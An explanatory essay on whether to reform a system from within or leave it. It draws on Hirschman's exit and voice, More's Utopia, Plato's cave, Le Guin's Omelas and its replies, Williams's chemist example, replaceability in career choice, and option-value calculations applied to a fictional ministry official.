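# Staying inside a system to change it, or leaving: stories, decision theory and embedded agency

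## What it means to be inside or outside a system

People who want to change an organisation, a state or a group they belong to can work on it from within, threaten to leave it, or leave and put pressure on it from outside. The *system* is whatever they are trying to change. A *member* is a person inside it who can stay or leave, and the *leadership* is whoever decides what the system does, such as an owner, a government or a set of managers.

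An official in a health ministry thinks her minister's plan to close forty rural clinics will cause deaths. She can argue against the plan in memos and meetings, threaten to resign if it goes ahead, or resign and tell the newspapers why. The minister can ignore her arguments, and while she makes them she is also helping to run the ministry that is closing the clinics. If she threatens to resign and then stays, the minister will take her next threat less seriously. If she resigns, she loses her salary and her seat in the meetings, and the minister may replace her with someone who likes the plan.

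### Three meanings of "outside"

Whether the official would do better "from outside" depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three different things.

Being outside the system may mean that the official has left the ministry. The minister can no longer give her orders, and she can no longer read the drafts. Leaving is often partial. She still lives in the country the ministry serves, and if her parents live near one of the forty clinics, the closures still affect her family.

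Whether someone is inside or outside a system may depend on whether she is able to leave. An official with a job offer from a university sits in the same meetings as a colleague who has no other prospects, and nothing on the organisation chart distinguishes them. But they have different options, and a minister who knows about the offer may treat them quite differently.

Being outside a system can also mean studying it without being part of it. A theorist can list the moves open to a minister and an official and work out the best one for each without changing anything in the ministry. The official can draw up the same list, but it includes her own choices. Her estimate of whether the minister will back down affects how firmly she speaks, which in turn affects whether he backs down. Research on *embedded agency* addresses this difficulty in general form. An embedded agent is part of the environment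 it reasons about and acts on, whereas a *dualistic agent* stands outside its environment and acts on it through fixed channels (the literature illustrates the two with invented characters, Emmy and Alexei). Most of the researchers have artificial or idealised agents in mind, and they seldom extend their work to ministries or companies.

A person can be outside a system in one of these senses but not in another. The official with the job offer is able to leave but has not left. Resigning would put her outside in one sense and end her being outside in another, because she could no longer leave. If outsiders can stand up to a minister because they do not depend on the ministry for a living, that is a good reason to keep a job offer in hand, but not yet a reason to accept it. The theorist's detachment gives no power over the ministry, though a member who sees the system clearly may feel as if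 she were already free of it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, a membership organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave or withdraw their support, which he called *exit*, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a union member quits or a citizen emigrates. Or they can try to change it by objecting, persuading or protesting, which he called *voice*. He thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a 2022 article by the political scientist Leonard Schoppa on the book's influence, describes Hirschman's dispute with Milton Friedman over school vouchers. Friedman favoured vouchers because parents could then express their views of a school directly, by moving their children. Hirschman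 answered that someone with less training in economics might suppose "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean whatever makes some members stay and speak up when they could leave. Some later writers use the word for staying and doing nothing, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.

Hirschman's most important claim for the official's case is that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave. He compared this to hydraulics, where pressure that escapes through exit is no longer available to drive voice. His example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about the teaching, and can afford the fees, move their children to private schools, although they could have told the head teacher exactly what had gone wrong. The school loses pupils, but because it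 is publicly funded it has little financial reason to improve, and officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly is sometimes better than weak competition, because it keeps the demanding parents inside, where they will complain.

The argument holds only if the people who leave are more vocal, or better at complaining, than those who stay, and if the leadership can ignore the loss. A car maker in a competitive market cannot ignore it, because it depends on sales, so exit alone may be enough to make it change. A ministry seems more like the school, since its budget does not shrink when an official resigns.

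Hirschman thought some governments had deliberately used emigration to reduce protest. In a follow-up paper, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) suggested that Fidel Castro let disaffected Cubans emigrate because he wanted little voice in Cuba but did not want the all-powerful secret police he would have needed to keep his opponents there. Cuba lost a great many skilled workers as a result. Hirschman also cited J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found a weak socialist vote and little labour militancy in provinces with high emigration, and the opposite in provinces with low emigration. This fits the hydraulic picture, in which emigration drains away protest, but MacDonald attributed the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, so we can't tell from the figures how much emigration itself reduced protest.

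In the 1974 paper, Hirschman also revised some of his views, mostly in favour of voice, and judged his earlier advocacy of it "too timid". In the book he had assumed that only loyalty made leaving difficult, but he came to think this was wrong even for ordinary business. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part must spend both again if it switches, regardless of loyalty. An official who has spent fifteen years learning how one ministry works is in a similar position.

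Hirschman had also treated voice as a chore. The protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake. He expected this mostly where the public interest is at stake. Customers stop buying a food that has lost its taste, but they complain about one that is a health hazard. He found a real example in American universities that owned shares. When they objected to a company's conduct on pollution or racial discrimination, they generally kept their shares and pressed for change, instead of following the old Wall Street rule of selling if you disliked the management. Hirschman quoted a book on ethical investment by John Simon and his co-authors at Yale, which recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

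Voice also conveys more information than exit. If someone resigns without giving reasons, the minister can learn at most that the person was unhappy, not which part of the clinic plan is at fault. Sometimes the leadership cannot learn even that. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move among several equally bad suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and has no sign that anything is wrong.

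### Leaving and speaking are two decisions

Hirschman wrote as if a discontented member had to choose between exit and voice. The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974) criticized the book's logic in *Review Article*, dismissing loyalty as an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. His more useful correction, which Schoppa reports, is that the member makes two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, so there are four possible combinations.

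| | Does not speak | Speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | *Silent staying*: the official drafts the closure orders and keeps her doubts to herself | *Vocal staying*: she sends the minister a memo against the plan |
| Leaves | *Silent leaving*: she takes the university post and mentions family reasons | *Vocal leaving*: she resigns and publishes her objections |

A threat to resign is a form of vocal staying, since the official is still in her job when she makes it, but its force comes from the possibility of exit. Silent staying is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. A minister who receives no memos and no resignations cannot tell from this alone whether the staff are contented or frightened.

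Barry's correction also narrows Hirschman's claim about the school. The school stops hearing from parents who leave quietly, but parents who leave and then write to the local paper have moved their complaints from school meetings to the press. Whether this reduces voice overall depends on who listens to whom. Some ministers will read a serving official's private memo carefully but dismiss the same words in a newspaper. Others habitually ignore memos and act only once parliament starts asking questions.

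People can also move from one combination to another. The official who took the university post and mentioned family reasons may publish her objections a year later, once the clinics have begun to close. Anyone classifying the ministry's resignations on the day she left would have counted her as a silent leaver.

Whether someone leaves quietly or vocally may affect their later career. When Hirschman wrote his follow-up, Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband were compiling resignations from the cabinet and certain other top posts in the United States and Britain since 1900. They wanted to know which officials had stated their dissent, which had left silently, and whether this affected their chances of returning to public office.

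### Leverage and the terms that go with it

Whichever course she takes, the official wants *leverage*, the power to influence the leadership's decisions through what she might do next. If the minister delays the closures for fear that the ministry's best statistician will quit, the statistician has leverage, even if she has never mentioned the clinics. The official's twenty years of distinguished service give her leverage only to the extent that they affect what she can still do.

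Her *outside option* is what she gets if she leaves instead of reaching an agreement, such as the university post with its salary and freedom to publish. The minister's outside option is the ministry as it would run without her. If a competent successor is available, her departure does the minister little harm, however good her own prospects are.

A *credible threat* is one that the person making it would have reason to carry out if ignored. "I will resign if you close the clinics" is credible from an official who already has the university's job offer, and much less credible from one who is a year short of a full pension. A credible threat can still fail, because the minister may believe the official and be glad to see her go.

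To compare her options, the official needs the concept of *expected value*, which is the worth of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. If writing memos has a one-in-ten chance of saving all forty clinics and otherwise saves none, its expected value is four clinics. A public resignation with a one-in-twenty chance of the same result has an expected value of two. These figures are invented, and a real official would struggle to find ones she trusted. But to do the calculation, she has to say what she thinks each option would achieve, which she would not have to do if she appealed to conscience or duty.

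Under these definitions, a member who leaves loses one kind of leverage, the threat to resign. Political scientists who have built formal versions of Hirschman's framework conclude that voice has no power without the ability to exit. If they are right, the official's memos have influence only because she might resign.

Hirschman would not have accepted that, because he held that people with nowhere else to go use voice with special energy. He pointed to the American parties' nominations of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972, when members far from the political centre got the candidates they wanted. On the standard model of party competition, those members should have been powerless because they had no other party to join. Both candidates then lost heavily, so the members had gained influence over their party but not over the country. Hirschman also cited a 1966 survey of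 Columbus, Ohio, by John Orbell and Toru Uno, who found Black residents more likely than white residents of similar status, in similar areas, to respond to neighbourhood problems with voice. He thought this was because segregated housing made it harder for them to move. The survey is better evidence that people speak up when they cannot leave than that speaking up gets results.

Schoppa argues that people with no way out have more reason to act together, and that leaders respond to collective pressure they could ignore from one person. He therefore expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and to be less responsive in between. Hirschman's declining school is an in-between case, because some of the critics can afford to leave and the parents who remain cannot credibly threaten to follow.

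Leaving also does not, by definition, remove all of a member's leverage. The official who has resigned can still testify to parliament, advise the minister's opponents or help the forty towns to organise, and a minister who foresees this may change course to prevent it. But her knowledge of the ministry becomes outdated, and her successor is already working on the plan. Whether people keep their leverage after they leave, or have it only while they could leave but haven't, is still an open question.

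## Stories about staying and leaving

When an official resigns, the minister can no longer use her skills, newspapers gain a witness, and a successor takes her job, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of these changes mattered. Writers of allegories and thought experiments avoid this problem by fixing most of the facts. For instance, if an author stipulates that leaving will achieve nothing, readers can ask whether it still makes a moral difference.

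Readers' answers are evidence about which considerations people think count, not about how organisations behave. Someone may feel certain that a chemist should turn down a job in a weapons laboratory without knowing how often a job refused on principle goes to someone worse. People who quote the stories tend to forget this, and the lesson they draw is often something the story's author assumed at the start.

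### The philosopher at court

Book I of Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) includes an argument about whether a wise man should work for a king. More makes himself a character, talking in a garden in Antwerp with his friend Peter Giles and Raphael Hythloday, an invented traveller who has seen some well-governed countries. More and Giles think Hythloday should join a prince's council. Hythloday answers that this would be slavery under another name, and that so many people court the favour of great men that nobody will miss him.

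Hythloday also expects that nobody would listen to him. He once dined with Cardinal Morton, the English chancellor, and argued against hanging thieves. The other guests scorned his proposals, then applauded them once they saw that the Cardinal did not dislike them. Hythloday concludes that courtiers care only for flattery. But the Cardinal, the only man at the table with real power, had listened, so the dinner is at least as good evidence that an adviser needs only one receptive superior.

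Hythloday then imagines himself in the French king's council, where the ministers are plotting to seize Italy. He would tell them that the king should stay at home and govern the country he already has. In a second imaginary council, the ministers want to fill the treasury by manipulating the coinage, staging a sham war and reviving forgotten laws to collect the fines. He would tell them about the Macarians, whose king swears never to keep more than a thousand pounds of gold.

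More agrees that these speeches would fail, but he blames the speeches. He compares a philosopher who lectures a war council to someone who interrupts a comedy by Plautus to recite Seneca. He thinks an adviser should play the part open to him and, where he cannot make things go well, make them go as little badly as possible. Being unable to control the winds, More says, is no reason to abandon a ship in a storm.

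The argument gets much of its force from the comparison to a ship. Staying is obviously right in a storm at sea, because there is nowhere else to go, everyone aboard wants to arrive alive, and nobody aboard caused the weather. But a king who plans to retake Naples is causing the trouble himself, and an adviser who keeps his government in good order may be helping him carry out the plan.

Hythloday replies that no court would tolerate More's tactful adviser. Someone who keeps quiet, or approves a wicked plan without enthusiasm, will be taken for a spy or a traitor. His colleagues will corrupt him before he can improve them, and even if he stays honest, he will share the blame for what they do. Hythloday compares him to preachers who bent Christ's rules because people would not live by them, and so let people sin with an easier conscience.

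Hythloday's court is a stipulation too. He describes a court where no one can have a private word or half-persuade a minister, and More's case for quiet influence fails without those possibilities. By Hythloday's own account, that kind of influence was possible at Morton's dinner table.

In More's Latin, the honest adviser comes closer to serving as a *cover* for other people's wickedness than to taking the blame for it. Taking the blame hurts only the adviser, but a cover is useful to the king, who would lose it if the adviser left. An adviser could therefore join a court and bargain by threatening to resign. Neither speaker considers this, because they discuss only whether Hythloday should join a court or stay away.

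Hythloday ends with a simile he takes from Plato. A man sees a crowd running out to enjoy the rain, knows he cannot persuade them to go back indoors, and sensibly stays dry. The comparison works because getting wet does the crowd little harm and doesn't hurt anyone else, whereas the French king's plans would harm his neighbours.

More himself joined Henry VIII's council soon after the book appeared and later became chancellor. He resigned in 1532, as Henry was taking control of the English Church, and tried to keep quiet about his reasons. Henry, behaving roughly as Hythloday had said kings do, would not accept More's silence and had him beheaded in 1535.

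### Going back into the cave

Plato also argued for going in. In Book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates describes prisoners who have been chained in a cave since childhood, facing a wall, and who take the shadows on it for the whole of reality. Someone frees one of them and drags him up into the daylight, where he slowly learns to look at real things and finally at the sun. If he went back down, he would do badly at the prisoners' contests in identifying shadows until his eyes adjusted to the dark, and they would decide that the journey had ruined his sight. If he tried to free them, they would kill him if they could. Plato's first readers would have thought of Socrates himself, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BC.

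Socrates still holds that the philosophers of his ideal city must go back down and take turns governing it. When his companion Glaucon objects that this forces a worse life on them, Socrates answers that the law is meant to serve the good of the whole city, and that these philosophers owe the city for their education. Philosophers in other cities, who grew up without that help, owe nothing and may stay out of politics.

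Plato stipulates that the man who returns to the cave is right. He has seen the sun, and once his eyes adjust he will judge the shadows far better than people who never left. In real life, someone who comes back may no longer understand the place he left. The prisoners' hostility is more reasonable than it looks, because a man who has seen the truth and a man with damaged eyes would both stumble in the dark, and the prisoners can't tell which one has returned.

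Socrates also favors these rulers because they have a good outside option. He thinks a city is best governed when its rulers are the people least eager to rule, which requires them to have a better life available elsewhere. People with nothing else to live for will fight over office. Hythloday thought a court would corrupt any honest person who entered it, whereas Plato would send in only people who would rather be somewhere else, like the official who keeps a university's job offer in her drawer.

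### Omelas and its replies

More and Plato both leave open the possibility that a wise member could do some good, but Ursula K. Le Guin removes it in "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). Omelas is a beautiful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, who lives in filth in a locked room. The citizens learn about the child as they grow up, and most are horrified at first but later accept the child's suffering. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back. The narrator cannot describe where they are going and admits that the place may not exist.

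Under the bargain in Le Guin's story, anyone who brought the child into the sunlight, washed it and fed it would end the city's prosperity that same day, according to the passages quoted in *Omelas, Hirschman, Altom* (Wagen, 2022). Even one kind word to the child would break the bargain, as Spencer Case notes in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*. A citizen could therefore free the child, but nobody can reform Omelas, in the sense of helping the child while preserving the city's prosperity. Leaving does not help the child, who stays locked up, and the story has no ruler who might worry about people leaving.

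The remaining question is *complicity*, or whether it is wrong to keep enjoying something that depends on another person's suffering when refusing it would not reduce that suffering. Case suggests that the walkers may leave because they refuse to take part in the abuse, think such happiness is not worth having, or find that they cannot be happy there. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, has no obvious reason to approve of leaving. A follower of Kant would condemn the bargain for using the child merely as a means, but that does not settle what a citizen should do about it. Case also points out that the walkers could have freed the child and chose not to, which may make them as complicit as the people who stay.

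None of this is about whether leaving puts pressure on the system. *The Worldmaking of N.K. Jemisin*, in The Nation, calls the departures a silent protest, but nobody in Omelas seems to notice them. An official's resignation is different if it leaves a minister short of a statistician or puts an angry witness in front of parliament. Le Guin also doesn't say what would happen if everyone left. Nobody would then benefit from the child's suffering, so leaving may be futile only because people do it one at a time.

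Wagen, a chemist writing about academic science, uses the story to introduce Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice. He reads Le Guin as approving of the walkers and asks when they would be right in real life. His answer depends on whether it would be harder to repair the existing system or to build a better one. He leans towards exit, because he thinks universities drive out the conscientious people whom reform would need, and because new research institutes have started up outside them. He concedes that these institutes together amount to less than one per cent of the established system. His case for leaving still requires an alternative to join, and Le Guin gave her walkers no destination that she could describe.

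*One Does Not Simply Walk Away from Omelas* presents a reading, credited to the LessWrong user Tobias H, in which Le Guin's target is our inability to believe in a happy city without a catch, rather than complicity. Her narrator describes a festival, asks whether we believe in it, assumes that we do not, and only then brings in the child. The reading fits this order very well but fits the title less well because, as Typebar Magazine's *Three Walks Back to Omelas* observes, the title emphasizes the people who reject the city.

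N. K. Jemisin took up the question of belief in *The Ones Who Stay and Fight* (2018). Her city, Um-Helat, is as happy as Omelas, and everyone in it matters equally. The narrator mocks the reader for finding this incredible, then reveals that some citizens secretly listen to broadcasts from our world and pick up the idea that some people matter less than others. The city's "social workers" have just killed a man for this, driving a pike through his spine and heart so that he died quickly. His small daughter swears revenge. One of the killers offers her a hand, and if she takes it, they will keep her in quarantine, explain why her father had to die and bring her up to be a social worker too. The narrator closes by urging the reader not to walk away, because the child needs someone to fight for her.

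Jemisin gives staying the purpose that Le Guin denied it, because the people who stay keep Um-Helat just. But she also stipulates that the idea spreads like an infection, that only force can stop it, and that the killers always recognise it correctly. Without those assumptions, Um-Helat executes people for listening to the radio. The daughter is the only person in the story who openly opposes the system, and it responds by offering her a job. Hythloday would have recognised that response, and he would also have noticed that the social workers are themselves contaminated by the idea they fight. The narrator mentions this contamination but says only that there are measures in place.

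In Isabel J. Kim's "Why Don't We Just Kill the Kid in the Omelas Hole" (2024), rebels murder the child, and disaster strikes until another child takes its place, according to Silverwolf's review of *Clarkesworld #209, February 2024*. In the extract in *Three variations on Omelas*, the lights go out across the city, "click, click, click", and the pipes burst. Silverwolf, who had read at least four other replies to Le Guin, thinks Kim shares their complaint that the original treats evil too passively.

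Kim's rebels try sabotage by killing the child, which none of Le Guin's citizens attempts. The killing does enormous damage to Omelas, but it doesn't end the bargain because the city can find another child. This outcome also depends on a stipulation. If the magic had required one particular child, or if the citizens had refused to choose a second, the killing would have ended the bargain for good. Typebar Magazine objects that Kim misreads Le Guin by assuming that the walkers leave because happiness requires too great a sacrifice. Perhaps she does, but her point about replacement doesn't depend on why they leave.

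### George the chemist

Kim's city replaces its victim, but an employer can also replace someone who refuses to take part, as in an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would push the work along faster. He wants George to take the job partly because this other man alarms him.

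A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he distrusts the reasoning that makes it look obvious. If only outcomes matter and George refuses the job, he is as responsible for what the other chemist then does as for his own actions. Williams calls this *negative responsibility*. He objects that it treats the other chemist as a mere link in a chain of causes, when he is a person with his own plans and George's refusal would only give him the chance to carry them out.

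Williams uses *integrity* to mean the connection between what a person does and the convictions behind it. Some convictions are commitments that people have built their lives around, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one. The utilitarian asks him to treat it as one satisfaction among others, and to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would lower the total. A zealous stranger's career ambitions would then determine what George does with his own life. Williams's objection is not that George would feel bad in the job. A consistent utilitarian would call such feelings irrational and give them little or no weight, whereas George takes them as a sign that the job is wrong.

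Williams does not think integrity should always decide the matter. In his companion example, an army captain tells a traveller called Jim that if he shoots one of twenty captives, the rest will go free, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams suspects the utilitarian is right that Jim should shoot the one. He gives no formula for telling the two cases apart, but insists that the decision must take into account the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's.

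Consequentialists, who judge actions or ways of living by their results, have a reply. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, argued that their theory need not cut people off from their own commitments. *The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, describes the resulting strategy, in which a "sophisticated" utilitarian adopts, or at least tolerates, motives that are not utilitarian. In George's case, a consequentialist might say that the world may go better if chemists find nerve gas so repellent that most of them cannot bring themselves to work on it. On this view, it is good that George feels that revulsion, and when he refuses the job he acts from a character that a consequentialist has reason to praise.

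The reply explains how a consequentialist can have deep commitments, but it does not make George's refusal the better act, because in Williams's example the research still goes faster if he refuses. Anyone who thinks he is right to refuse, rather than merely forgivable, still has to say that it matters who does the research.

Williams conceded that examples like this restrict the options arbitrarily. George cannot look for a third job, persuade other chemists to refuse, or join the laboratory and warn the public about what it makes. He is also told for certain who will replace him, whereas a real applicant would have to guess both that and how much worse the replacement would be. The benefit of accepting depends on George staying unenthusiastic for years among colleagues who reward enthusiasm. Williams doesn't say whether he could, and Hythloday would have expected those colleagues to win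 him over.

The older chemist, who has had less attention than George, has stayed despite his misgivings and is using his influence over hiring to slow the weapons research down. He may be a good example of quiet influence, but he is also trying to recruit a reluctant young man who has a family to feed.

### Whether there is an outside

Hythloday can remain a private traveller, and George can remain unemployed. In two twentieth-century images, the way out of the system is harder to find or does not exist.

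The therapists Paul Watzlawick, John Weakland and Richard Fisch used a nightmare in their book *Change* (1974) to explain why some problems survive every effort to solve them. A dreamer can run, hide, fight or jump off a cliff, but switching between these never ends the nightmare. Only waking does, and waking is not something one does within the dream. They called a change that leaves the system as it was *first-order change*, and a change of the system itself *second-order change*. The idea came partly from group theory, a branch of mathematics. For example, adding whole numbers always gives another whole number, however many times one does it.

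They were writing about patients and families, but applied to a ministry, the image suggests an uncomfortable possibility about resigning. If the minister has always dealt with dissent by replacing the dissenter, the ministry may have a routine for memos, threats and resignations, and an official who resigns in protest may only be making another move inside the dream. Watzlawick and his colleagues stipulated, however, that everything the dreamer can do is part of the dream. A member of a real organisation cannot know in advance whether this is true of their own options, and if they assume it is, they may give up on a move that would have worked.

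The same book contains a puzzle in which the solver has to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pencil. Most people fail because they keep their lines inside the square, although the rules allow them to go outside it.

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, denied that knowledge has any equivalent of waking up. He compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, and can never put into dry dock and start again with the best materials. When they take out a beam, they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship keeps them afloat. They may end up with an entirely new ship, but only by rebuilding it piece by piece. Neurath thought that nobody, theorists included, can step outside all their beliefs at once to check them.

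Neurath's boat seems to support reforming institutions from within, but only because his sailors have no way to leave. An official can resign from a ministry, but she would find it much harder to leave the national economy, and she cannot leave the language she argues in. The analogy therefore fits large systems better than small ones. It also leaves out people who profit from a system's faults.

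The nightmare and the boat cannot both describe the same system. In the nightmare, no series of moves from inside changes anything fundamental, while Neurath's sailors can eventually replace every plank. Which one an organisation resembles probably depends on whether its members can change the rules for making changes. A political party is like the boat if its members can rewrite the procedure for choosing a leader, and closer to the nightmare if they can only choose between candidates the current leaders have approved.

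Someone who wants a story to justify staying or leaving can find one for either, because the authors fixed the relevant facts so differently.

| Story | Does leaving change the system? | Does staying change the member? | Is there a replacement? | Is there an outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More's ship in a storm | No | Not considered | Not considered | Only the sea |
| Hythloday's court | No | Yes, it corrupts or discredits him | Yes, many willing courtiers | Yes, private life |
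| Plato's cave | No, unless he returns | Yes, prisoners take shadows for reality | Yes, philosophers rule in turn | Yes, and life there is better |
| Omelas | No | Yes, most come to accept the bargain | Not needed | Perhaps not |
| Um-Helat | No, it abandons the child | Yes, the work contaminates the enforcers | Yes, the daughter may become an enforcer | Our world, by signal only |
| Kim's Omelas | Not the main issue; sabotage changes it briefly | Not the main issue | Yes, another child | Not the main issue |
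| George the chemist | Yes, refusing speeds up the research | Not considered | Yes, and a more zealous one | Yes, unemployment |
| The nightmare | Yes, waking ends it | Not considered | Not considered | Yes, but no act in the dream leads there |
| Neurath's boat | Nobody can leave | Not considered | Yes, for planks | No |

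## Staying or leaving as one person's decision

Suppose the official takes her minister's behaviour as given. He will respond to memos and meetings in his own way, and she cannot change that by threatening to resign. She then has to decide only what to do with her own next few years. Most of the useful work on this kind of decision comes from people studying other problems, such as which career a graduate should choose or whether to build on wild land.

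### What a successor would do

In the earlier calculation, the official's memos had an expected value of four clinics. That is the value of her staying only if nobody would write memos after she left. If her successor's memos would have an expected value of three, her staying saves one clinic on average. The degree to which someone else would do the same work is her *replaceability*.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker in a poor country. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire a slightly weaker applicant who would save nine, so her taking the job would save one extra life a week. MacAskill thinks she would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of her salary, because the person who would otherwise take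 that job would give away very little.

The same subtraction can favour taking a harmful job. If Sophie turns down a post at a petrochemical company, another engineer, who probably cares less about emissions, will take it. MacAskill argues that the people climate change hurts most would ask her to take the job if they were well informed. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else in his place would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill grants that integrity gives George the chemist a reason to refuse the weapons job, but thinks many graduates have no commitment that such a job would violate.

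The argument is harder to make when the member changes who suffers. An official who draws up the closure list may spare ten clinics that her successor would have closed, but close five that he would have kept. The patients of those five clinics are worse off because she stayed. MacAskill discusses a similar case, a trader whose speculation hurts different people than her replacement's would have. He thinks she may still have good reason to take the job if she does less harm overall and doesn't intend any of it. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement, he thinks the good she does with her salary must be much greater than the harm.

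MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that promoted the replaceability argument in its early days. Its partial retraction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), apologises for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero, and for having used this as a partial defence of harmful work. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, or the next-best candidate may be much worse. A candidate who doesn't get the job will also do something else, possibly something valuable. Even if a person's true impact is half of what it seems, someone in a very harmful job still does a great deal of harm.

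For someone already inside, the last of these effects runs in reverse. When the official resigns, her successor may stop whatever he was doing before. She will also do work of her own at the university. A full comparison would include both, though she probably can't estimate either very well.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn objects that some firms hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts. An extra employee at such a firm displaces nobody, and the firm is one person smaller if that employee leaves. In the textbook model Kuhn uses, the effect of an extra worker on total employment depends on the ratio e_d/(e_s + e_d), where e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers and workers respond to changes in pay. If they respond equally, the ratio is a half. If employers will take any number of good people at the going wage, it is one. In comments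 on the post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one more worker creates between 0.2 and 0.8 extra jobs, and Paul Christiano doubted that even Kuhn's firms are an exception, because they will raise their standards over time as more good people apply.

The evidence is better on what losing a worker costs an employer. In *How Substitutable Are Workers*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The dead workers' colleagues earned about 0.6 per cent more in the following year and were more likely to stay, which suggests that the firms needed them more. If replacements had been easy to find, the death should have made no difference to the colleagues' pay. Using a model fitted to these results, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278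 per cent of a year's salary, whereas surveys of employers typically suggest about a month's pay. Replacement costs were higher where few people outside the firm had the right skills.

These figures are a reason not to assume that a ministry can replace its best statistician by next month. But the records exclude civil servants, and they cover deaths, which give an employer no notice. The cost to the firm is also weak evidence of how many clinics the successor would save, since a ministry might spend two years' salary finding a statistician who then writes the same memos.

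A moral objection remains even if the official knows precisely what her successor would do. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* argues that replaceability alone could justify any job, from drug dealing to dropping a nuclear bomb, provided someone equally competent and less kind would otherwise do it. MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, partly because a morally sensitive person could not bring herself to pursue one. The post replies that many people who do terrible things think of themselves as good. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests excluding work that is wrong in itself, such as gross violations of people's rights. That would rule out working as a hit man but perhaps not as a banker. This limit seems reasonable, though whether it rules out drafting closure orders could be hard to settle.

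### What waiting can be worth

The official may not yet know whether the ministry can change. She can stay now and still resign next year, but if she resigns today she cannot easily get her post back. Staying therefore has some *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers irreversible development when the benefits of preserving the land are uncertain. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed business investment in a similar way in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

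Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building today brings in revenue worth $2,200 on average, a profit of $600. The owner could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. That gives an even chance of a $1,700 profit a year from now, which is worth about $773 today, or about $173 more than building immediately.

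Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent. In both, the value of the option is

E[max{A, B}] − max{E[A], E[B]},

where A and B are the later payoffs of the two choices and E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of fixing the choice beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who has seen the news can always make the choice she would have made without it. Fisher points out that waiting is worth something only if the decision maker will learn from it, and the information is worth something only if she can still act on it.

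These economists' reasoning applies to the official's choice, though none of them was writing about resignations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving now is worth 0. Staying for one period has a value of -1, which covers her effort and whatever harm she helps to do in that time, and by the end of it she learns whether reform is possible. There is a 0.3 chance that it is, in which case her staying is worth 10. If reform is impossible, leaving at that point adds 0, while staying on subtracts a further 5.

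If she will leave on bad news, staying for the first period is worth

−1 + (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0) = 2.

She should therefore stay, although reform will probably turn out to be impossible. The advantage comes entirely from being able to choose after the news, which raises her later payoff from 0 to 3, while she gives up 1 to get the news. If she had to choose now between staying for good and leaving after one period, leaving would be better, because staying for good would bring an average later payoff of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5.

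The official has to stay to learn whether reform is possible. The landowner's case is different because, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value*, the facts in Arrow and Fisher's original setting emerge with time, whatever anyone decides about the land. If the official could read about reform in the newspapers and also get her old job back, she could leave today, return if the news was good and expect 0.3 × 10, or 3, which is better than staying. A member on a secondment or an unpaid sabbatical may be in roughly this position, but most people who resign in protest are not.

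### When the member changes

People inside institutions often talk about keeping their options open. In the example, however, the option is worth something only if the official really would leave on bad news. If she would stay on anyway, the value of staying for the first period is

−1 + (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 5) = −1.5.

Let q be the chance that she really leaves when the news is bad. The value of staying is then

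2 − 3.5(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An official who thinks she is as likely to leave as not should still stay, but one who gives herself a one-in-three chance should resign today, while she still wants to.

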